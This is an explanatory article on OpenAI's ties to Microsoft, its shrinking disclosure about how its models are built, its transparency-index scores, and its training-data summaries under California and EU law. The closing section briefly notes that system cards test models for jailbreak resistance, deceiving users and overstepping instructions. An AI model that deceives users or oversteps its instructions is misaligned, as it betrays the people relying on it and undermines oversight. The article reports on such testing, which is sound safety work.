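# OpenAI's transparency and its ties to Microsoft as governance risks

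## How OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft, and why critics see a risk

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the for-profit company that builds and sells its models. Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and has supplied much of its computing power.

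Critics see a governance risk in this arrangement, meaning a chance that those who control an AI laboratory will make or permit harmful decisions because oversight of them is weak, uninformed or compromised by conflicts of interest. A laboratory can carry this risk without having harmed anyone. They say that OpenAI reveals too little about its models, safety tests and conduct, and that its need for Microsoft's money weakens the people whose job is to put its mission before profit. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI has long held that its mission requires a great deal of money.

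### From donated computing to a $10 billion investment

OpenAI's founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive; Greg Brockman, now president; the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever; and Elon Musk. In early filings that Fortune (2026) reviewed, the nonprofit gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return."

OpenAI needed a lot of expensive computing power, because training a large AI model ties up thousands of specialised chips. The news site GeekWire traced its early suppliers through more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. The first was Amazon, which gave OpenAI $50 million of computing in return for a $10 million commitment. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft, spread over three years, and OpenAI switched. A year later OpenAI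 wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it," and OpenAI took the project to Google.

In those years OpenAI could choose its suppliers and leave them, and it used that freedom. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips OpenAI used).

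But donations would not be enough to fund OpenAI's later work. By 2017 the founders were quarrelling over how a nonprofit could raise billions of dollars and whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any for-profit arm, according to the trial evidence in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018.

That same year OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that critics and defenders have both quoted since. Its stated mission is to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty," meaning its duty of loyalty, was to humanity, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also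 committed to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company beneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn returns up to a set maximum, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, with a licence to sell products built on its technology. In an email that GeekWire quotes, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining." She added that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure, its cloud business. The cap applied only to returns on the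 investment, not to what Microsoft earned from Azure.

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days with Microsoft's support.

OpenAI's exclusive tie to Microsoft then loosened. Groza, in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, dates the change from June 2024, when OpenAI began to use computing capacity from Oracle. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other suppliers once Microsoft had had the chance to provide the capacity. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders'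 interests. The conversion removed the caps on investors' returns and left Microsoft with 27 percent of the new company and the Foundation with 26 percent. OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 the two companies loosened their agreement further and dropped the "AGI clause," under which some of Microsoft's rights would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI.

### Disclosure, candour, control, influence and dependence

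Complaints about OpenAI often run together things that need quite different evidence.

Disclosure is what the company tells the public. It includes technical transparency, which covers the data, computing power and training methods used to build a model, as well as the model's size. It also includes safety disclosure, which is public or third-party access to a model's risk tests, their results and the safeguards that OpenAI applied. Disclosure also covers the company's own affairs. For example, the public did not hear of the 2021 investment until January 2023, and as late as March 2025, Groza wrote that neither company had confirmed the sum.

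Candour is about whether executives give their own board and staff the information they need to do their jobs. It is separate from public disclosure, and a company can have either without the other. Two of OpenAI's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. In filings that GeekWire read, Altman responds that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology.

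Formal control rests on votes, board seats or contractual approval rights. Microsoft has never had a vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board, but the 2019 partnership agreement required its approval for certain structural changes to the for-profit arm. Microsoft has also had informal influence, the ability to shape decisions without a legal right to do so. When Altman was negotiating his return in November 2023, he ran the names of possible new directors past Microsoft's Nadella and Scott, who turned some down.

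A company depends on a partner when losing the partner's money, computing power or customers would badly damage it. This can be true even if the partner never threatens to withdraw them. In early 2026, OpenAI named its dependence on Microsoft as a business risk, telling prospective investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute," according to Newsfilter. Dependence can also run both ways. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome of the 2023 crisis would have been OpenAI's people leaving for a competitor of Microsoft's. Microsoft has built its AI products on OpenAI's models, so it has its own reasons not to damage OpenAI.

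### The critics' argument in four steps

Different people press different parts of the case. Put together, it runs like this:

1. OpenAI's promises need overseers who are able to refuse profitable acts.
2. Outsiders and overseers cannot see enough to judge which acts to refuse.
3. Microsoft could make a refusal costly.
4. That pressure has changed safety decisions.

If the first three claims are true, there is a governance risk in the sense defined above. The fourth claim is about what has already happened, and a reader can accept the other three but doubt it.

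The best-organised advocate of the first premise is Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. In *An Open Letter*, the campaign asks state officials to keep the nonprofit in control and quotes Altman's 2017 statement that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." The Charter's promise to stop competing illustrates the concern. If a rival were two years from AGI, keeping that promise would mean giving up what might be the most valuable product in history. Shareholders would have strong reason to object, so somebody would need the power to overrule them.

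The promise's status has since become uncertain. Not For Private Gain, which compares the safeguards before and after October 2025, lists it as surviving the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter. But OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that, according to the website Index.vn, do not mention stepping aside for a rival. Ebrahim, a critic whom Fortune interviewed, also says that neither the Foundation's mission statement nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

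Toner and McCauley are the main witnesses for the second premise, at least as it concerns the board. Toner testified that the ChatGPT launch did not surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed." She also thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate processes for decisions that materially affected its mission. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Outsiders' complaint is about what OpenAI publishes. OpenAI had given notice in its 2018 Charter that, although it published most of its research, it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. These concerns have some merit, since people could misuse a full recipe for a powerful model. They are a weaker reason for withholding the results of safety tests, and OpenAI predicted in the Charter that sharing safety research would become more important.

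Musk has argued longest that Microsoft has too much influence over OpenAI. "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft," he wrote in September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Groza, more cautiously, thinks OpenAI's early reliance on Microsoft for computing power raised justified concerns about whether it could depart from Microsoft's interests. The most concrete evidence comes from Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive. Her notes from 2022 record that $100 million in revenue was the goal people inside the company cited most that year. In her deposition, she recalled Altman saying that hitting the target was important to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI then expanded its sales effort.

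This is good evidence that Microsoft's money came with expectations and that OpenAI changed its behaviour to meet them. It isn't evidence about safety, because investors often set revenue targets and a bigger sales team does not by itself make a model more dangerous.

The fourth premise needs more evidence, specifically a decision about testing, release or safeguards that would have gone the other way without the pressure. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would start charging. Altman asked what he preferred, and Nadella answered that sooner was best. An investor was telling the chief executive his preference directly, at the chief executive's invitation. But the exchange doesn't establish the fourth premise, because it concerned a $20 subscription and OpenAI then delayed the launch over what Altman called "legal issues."

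### The case for taking the money

Defenders also cite the Charter, which says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is right, a safety-minded laboratory that falls behind has little say in how AGI arrives. Staying at the front costs billions, which few besides large investors can provide. OpenAI says that Musk himself agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure, and that the talks failed because he wanted full control.

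The early history gives some support to the argument that OpenAI could not have kept relying on donations. Microsoft was willing to donate $50 million of computing in 2016, when the publicity justified the expense. When OpenAI later made a much larger request, Microsoft's executives worked out the finances and declined. They agreed to $1 billion only when the deal offered them cloud revenue and a licence.

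Groza also defends such deals on competition grounds, because they let young companies use computing power that they could never build themselves. By March 2025 she thought the loosening of the partnership had "all but erased" the earlier worries about OpenAI's independence. In court, OpenAI's lawyers called the Foundation one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world, pointing to its stake in the company, then worth roughly $200 billion.

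A rich foundation can pay for a lot of good works, but that doesn't quite answer the critics, who ask whether it can say no to the company that made it rich. A larger stake gives it more reason not to. The need for capital is a stronger defence, though it shows only that OpenAI needed big investors, not that it needed one on these terms. In a single sentence of its Charter, OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to keep conflicts of interest to a minimum, two aims that are in tension. The two sides mostly disagree about whether OpenAI kept that promise while raising the money.

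### *Musk v. Altman* as a source of evidence

Much of what outsiders know about the two companies' dealings comes from one lawsuit. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. By the time of the trial, his two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose to another use. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the alleged breach. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in January 2026 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the charitable trust claim.

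Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman off OpenAI's board. The three-week trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) lists Musk, Altman, Brockman, Nadella, Toner and McCauley among the witnesses. Altman and OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this.

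On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they got no further than the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, or whether Microsoft had helped them. The jury also didn't rule on OpenAI's counter-charge that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. So the case neither clears OpenAI's conduct nor proves that a charity was stolen.

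Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His prospects look poor, as Gonzalez Rogers suggested, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Even a win might not settle much. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal court will consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

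Musk also has antitrust claims pending in the same court. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for these and other remaining claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). She also issued an order that could lead to a hearing of the antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, though Swift and Wilts (2026) write in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that it is unclear whether the claims "have legs."

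The lawsuit's documents are more useful than its verdict, but they need to be read with care. Musk runs xAI, a for-profit AI company that competes with OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers remarked on the irony of his complaining about OpenAI's structure while building a business "in the exact space." His lawyers chose many of the exhibits. GeekWire describes the batch it reported on as a partial record selected to support his case, and the public copies omit some information, including the names of the people Microsoft's executives rejected as directors.

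Musk's lawyers chose which emails to file, but that doesn't make the emails false. In March 2018 Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in writing whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and said he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back." He had no motive to invent that for Musk's benefit six years before the suit. The selection does weaken conclusions drawn from what is missing, because Musk's lawyers had no reason to file any emails in which Microsoft's executives deferred to the nonprofit. Trial testimony is somewhat more reliable, because the other side could cross-examine the witnesses.

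Law360 reports that during the trial Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the parties from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. The case therefore produced a great deal of evidence about money and control, but much less about whether Microsoft's money ever changed a safety decision.

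## What OpenAI discloses about how its models are built

Critics say outsiders can't see enough to judge what OpenAI is doing. They are largely right when it comes to how the company builds its models. OpenAI described its early language models in detail but stopped doing so in 2023. It has disclosed somewhat more since then, mostly when it gives a model away or when a law requires it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

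In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it released four versions of increasing size and watched for abuse. When it released the largest that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

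OpenAI had held back the trained model, the training code and the dataset, but it published a paper giving GPT-2's design and size (1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The paper also explained how OpenAI had gathered the text, from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This was enough for two researchers from Brown University to rebuild the model in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version.

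The 2020 paper on GPT-3 was just as informative. It gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI still published the exact composition of the training data. But OpenAI kept the trained model to itself, sold access to it, and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it built GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. The report it published with GPT-4 in March 2023 ran to 98 pages, nearly all of them about what the model could do and how OpenAI had tested it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the company's models, credits the report with useful information on capabilities, limitations and safety work, but notes that OpenAI left out the architecture, parameter count, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. The only details OpenAI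 gave about how it built the model were that GPT-4 used the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback.

OpenAI explained the omissions in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4." It also said it planned to give more details to some third parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

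Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, wrote on Twitter that the report had settled whether OpenAI deserved the "Open" in its name. He told The Verge that people need to know what went into a model to predict where it will fail, and that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had set a "bad precedent," though he accepted that a company has every right to keep its methods private. He asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

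Their complaints are about using and repairing the model, but they also apply to oversight, because an independent expert would need much the same information to challenge a release.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in The Verge and said the company had been "wrong" to share its research in the past. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," but he expected that to change as models became capable of great harm. He considered training data a technology and said OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count.

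### Testing the two reasons: competition and safety

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Five years later, Sutskever ranked competition as the main reason, which is awkward for a laboratory that had promised to stop competing if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first.

Competition is still a believable motive, because a rival who knows a model's size and the computing power used to build it knows roughly how much to spend to match it. Google makes the same argument for withholding its computing figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that competitors could combine those figures with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data to work out Google's approach.

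The benefit of this secrecy is less clear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models now trail the closed ones by about four months. Secrecy has not kept competitors far behind, though the gap might be even smaller if the leading companies published everything.

The safety argument justifies withholding some facts but not others. A complete training recipe could help a hostile group build a dangerous model, but knowing how much water a training run used or what the data labellers earned would not. OpenAI withheld both of those facts for o3, its flagship model in early 2025. Google's point that small facts add up is a fair reply about model size and computing power, but it doesn't apply to wages.

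Sutskever was right, though, that the safety argument would get stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the company's September 2026 model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. There are good reasons to keep criminals from learning how to build such a model. But OpenAI had no such model in 2023, when it stopped publishing the details of how it builds its models.

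OpenAI probably also withholds details of its training data to protect itself from copyright lawsuits, though it did not give this reason. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for copying their work, and a company that lists its training data may be giving evidence to the people suing it. Wan and colleagues think this litigation discourages disclosure across the industry.

### Open-weight models and GPT-6 Astra

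In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and modify it. OpenAI also disclosed details of how it built the two models, including the larger one's size (about 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active at any one time) and the computation used to train it (2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s). OpenAI had refused to disclose such details for GPT-4.

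OpenAI was still vague about the training data, which it described as trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. That is normal for open-weight models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

So OpenAI is fairly open about the models it gives away but discloses little about the better ones it sells. This fits the competitive explanation well and the safety explanation less well, since a company can withdraw a model that it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Safety may still have played some part, however, because the open models are weaker.

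OpenAI went back to disclosing very little with GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, has a section called "Model Data and Training." Only one sentence there describes the data, saying that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest is mostly a general account of how OpenAI's reasoning models learn. The section doesn't give the model's parameter count, architecture or computing power.

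OpenAI did volunteer one number at the launch. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, the company said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Without the length of the training run, nobody can calculate from this how much computing the training used.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) compares OpenAI's disclosures with other companies'. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT pick each company's flagship model and ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company has made public, giving one point for each yes.

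In the 2025 edition, 34 of the questions are "upstream," about the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. The remaining 36 are "downstream," about how people use the model and how the company polices that use. Two researchers score each answer separately, which produced the same score 89.4 percent of the time in 2025, and settle any disagreement by discussion. Each company can then contest its scores or disclose more, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

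The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three editions. The first, in October 2023, scored ten companies using public information, and their average score was 37. The top score was 54, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the lowest was 12. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) put the same 100 questions to 14 developers but asked them to write their own reports. The average rose to 58, largely because the companies' reports included information they had never published before. In December 2025, with new questions and 13 companies, the average fell to about 41.

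OpenAI scored 48, then 49, then 35. Six companies have appeared in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

OpenAI ranked second of the six in 2023, fourth in 2024 and fifth in 2025. Its score rose by one point in 2024, but others improved much more. In 2025 its score fell by 14 points.

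OpenAI's 2025 score varied widely by subject, because the company is unusually secretive about how it builds models but better than most at reporting their risks. It earned at most 3 of 34 points on the upstream questions, and none for the properties of its data, computing power or basic facts about the model. It earned 60 percent of the points on risks, against an industry average of 32 percent, and 80 percent on the safeguards built into the model, against an average of 37 percent. It was one of only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

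OpenAI disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 on at least two subjects. It named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025, though nine of the 13 companies did. It had also previously explained that it enforced its rules for users through automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans. In the system card for o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a line about the model refusing some requests for images.

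### Why one of OpenAI's answers scored zero

The researchers' first question in 2025 was how a company acquires its training data. They listed six methods and a seventh category for anything else. The six were using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create it and having AI models generate it. The company only had to state which methods it used.

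OpenAI's answer about training data in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scored questionnaire for o3, repeats the o3 system card. OpenAI wrote that it trained the model on "diverse datasets," including public material from the internet, information "that we partner with third parties to access," and material from its own users, trainers and researchers.

The answer scored zero because, in the scorers' words, "the exact data acquisition methods used are unclearly stated." OpenAI didn't say whether the publicly available information came from a downloaded dataset, its own crawler or both, or whether its partnerships involved licences. It didn't distinguish its customers' chats from the work of paid trainers, and it didn't mention AI-generated data. It also wrote "including," so it may have used other methods that it didn't list.

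The researchers supplied a two-sentence example of an answer that would pass. In it, an imaginary company says that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates some with AI models, and that it uses neither new human-made data nor data from its own products. Such an answer would give a competitor almost no useful information and a terrorist even less, so neither of OpenAI's stated reasons for secrecy explains why it hasn't written something similar.

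OpenAI answered 24 of the first 29 questions with only "Not disclosed." It did earn a point for web crawling, because it named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it.

### The limits of the index

The new test partly explains the 14-point fall. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new questions, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also made some questions harder, so a company no longer earned a point for a vague list of what its model could do. OpenAI's rank among the six companies is better evidence than the size of its fall, because the researchers scored all six on the same questions.

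Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high on average as those for which the researchers had to search for information, partly because a company can reveal things that no search would find. OpenAI wrote its own report but still scored 11 points lower than Anthropic, which did not. With two exceptions, Anthropic had disclosed everything that OpenAI had.

The score measures whether a company publishes information about its practices, not whether those practices are good. A company can earn the point for data workers' pay and conditions by admitting that it doesn't know what they are. A laboratory could score 100 and still release something dangerous. One that scores 20 could have excellent safeguards, but nobody outside could check them, which is itself a governance risk.

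The results are also getting old. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index does not include GPT-6 Astra. It also excludes the gpt-oss models, because the researchers chose each company's flagship as of May 2025.

### What OpenAI published when the law required it

Two governments now require AI companies to summarise their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires any developer that has offered Californians a generative AI system since January 2022 to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on its website (California Legislature, 2024). The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts twelve categories of information that the summary must cover. The law sets no specific penalty for failing to comply, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

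OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in about 260 words and names no datasets. OpenAI describes its sources in nearly the same words that had scored zero on the index, and adds that it uses synthetic data, which AI models generate. It acknowledges that some of the material may be under copyright and that some contains personal information. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens."

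Goodwin found that OpenAI had touched on each of the twelve categories, and that Anthropic's document was more structured. So OpenAI may well have complied with the law, which asks only for a high-level summary, but it disclosed little. At the end of the page, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more information, and the latest card has only one sentence on data.

The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure. Companies must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. In July 2025, the Commission issued a template for the summary, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, and the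 requirement took effect on August 2.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days later. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the company for publishing only a very brief description of the data, far short of what the form required. Google and Mistral did much the same with their new models. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries that followed the form, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

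They risked little at that point, because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30. It now states on its website that it publishes these summaries in accordance with its obligations under the Act. The dates suggest that the threat of a fine led OpenAI to publish the summaries, which the legal duty alone had not done.

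OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September, one day before the model went on sale in the EU. The seven-page summary is the fullest account of training data the company has given for a recent flagship model. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI confirms that it used public datasets, web crawling, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, data it commissioned from professionals, and data generated with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The summary comes close to answering the question that OpenAI had failed on the index a year before.

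But OpenAI leaves out the details that a copyright holder would need. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. In the form's space for the most relevant websites it crawled, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources." Asked whether it had bought licences from rightsholders, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" and wrote that it "enters into broad partnerships with third parties." OpenAI argues in court that it can use copyrighted work without paying, so it may not want to call its deals licences for training data.

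OpenAI's dates for its data are puzzling too. It gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before the company existed, yet the only crawler it names is its own. In the California summary, it wrote that it began collecting data in about 2018. The 2013 date may refer to pages that somebody else had gathered, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Google and Anthropic do not do much better than OpenAI. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to grade the European summaries, and a group at Trinity College Dublin publishes the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. All six OpenAI summaries it has graded, including GPT-6 Astra's, got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's got C and D+, and Google's did slightly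 better than OpenAI's, with C+ and C. The small French company Pleias got A+ for both, so at least a small developer with fewer secrets can fill in the form properly.

AI Accountability Lab could not find a public summary for four OpenAI models that it thinks need one: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, the video generator Sora 2 and gpt-oss. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might not need its own if the published summary for a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, covers the same training. The lab also reported in August that no company had named the specific websites it crawls. Some of these omissions may be due to honest confusion, since MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of a key requirement, to list the "top 10 percent," was unclear.

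The Commission's AI Office will have to decide whether such answers are good enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to AI companies on August 24, 2026. The Dublin group says that the office is investigating compliance with the summary rule in particular. If the office gets full answers, it may learn things about OpenAI's models that the public doesn't know, which would reduce the governance risk even without more public disclosure.

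### Does Microsoft's stake explain the secrecy?

If Microsoft has captured OpenAI, as Musk says, that might also explain OpenAI's secrecy about how its models are built. Microsoft paid for privileged access to OpenAI's technology, and that access is worth less if anyone can read how it works.

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that Microsoft's investment made OpenAI less open. In January 2016, more than three years before Microsoft invested, Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024. It also withheld the full GPT-2 five months before Microsoft's first investment, and described GPT-3 in detail ten months after that investment. The break in 2023 came soon after Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, but also soon after ChatGPT had shown other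 large technology companies what they lacked, so the timing supports Sutskever's explanation equally well.

Companies with other backers withhold the same information. Anthropic's large investors include Amazon and Google, and in 2025 it got the same result as OpenAI on 85 of the 100 questions in the index. It answered 27 questions identically, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages. Google and Amazon, which can fund their own models, earned no points for disclosing basic information about those models. Musk's xAI scored 14 out of 100, tied for last, and sued California to block AB 2013.

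Microsoft's record is mixed. It scored 62 in the 2024 index for its small open-weight model Phi-2, 13 points more than OpenAI, but declined to take part in 2025. The Dublin group gives several of Microsoft's recent models C+ and C, slightly better than OpenAI's grades, but the Phi-4 summary got a D and an F, the worst result in the table.

Pressure from investors and the pursuit of profit may partly explain why some companies disclose little, since most of those that disclose the least have a great deal of money at stake, but the profit motive can also push a company towards openness if its customers ask for it. IBM, which answers to shareholders, scored 95, and Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups with private investors, scored 72 and 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know what is in a model because they take on some of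 its risks. Most people who use ChatGPT have less use for a list of data sources.

IBM also has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a rival gains little by copying a model that cheap. The comparison shows that a profit-seeking company can be transparent, but OpenAI could lose more by publishing as much.

Microsoft's investment probably adds to the pressure on OpenAI to withhold technical details, because the more an investor has paid for a technical lead, the more it stands to lose if OpenAI gives that lead away. But any investor seeking a return would have the same interest, and so would OpenAI employees who hold shares. To blame Microsoft in particular, critics would need more direct evidence, such as a contract term or an email in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to withhold those details.

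## What OpenAI discloses about safety tests

OpenAI did much better on the transparency index's questions about risks than on those about how it built o3, so critics who say that outsiders can't see enough have a weaker case on safety. To judge whether a model should be on sale, an outsider needs to know what harm it could help someone do, how the company tested for that and what safeguards it added. These matter much more than the model's size, and a company can disclose them while keeping its training data secret.

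Overseers need test results before release, for the version that people will use, and preferably from a tester who doesn't work for the company. OpenAI has fallen short on each of these at least once.

### System cards and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI normally publishes a system card with each new model. The card reports how often the model complies with harmful requests, how well it resists "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around its safety training), and whether it deceives users or oversteps its instructions. It usually includes some results from outside testers and a description of the safeguards.

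The card's section on severe risks follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for models that could do great damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human involvement. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

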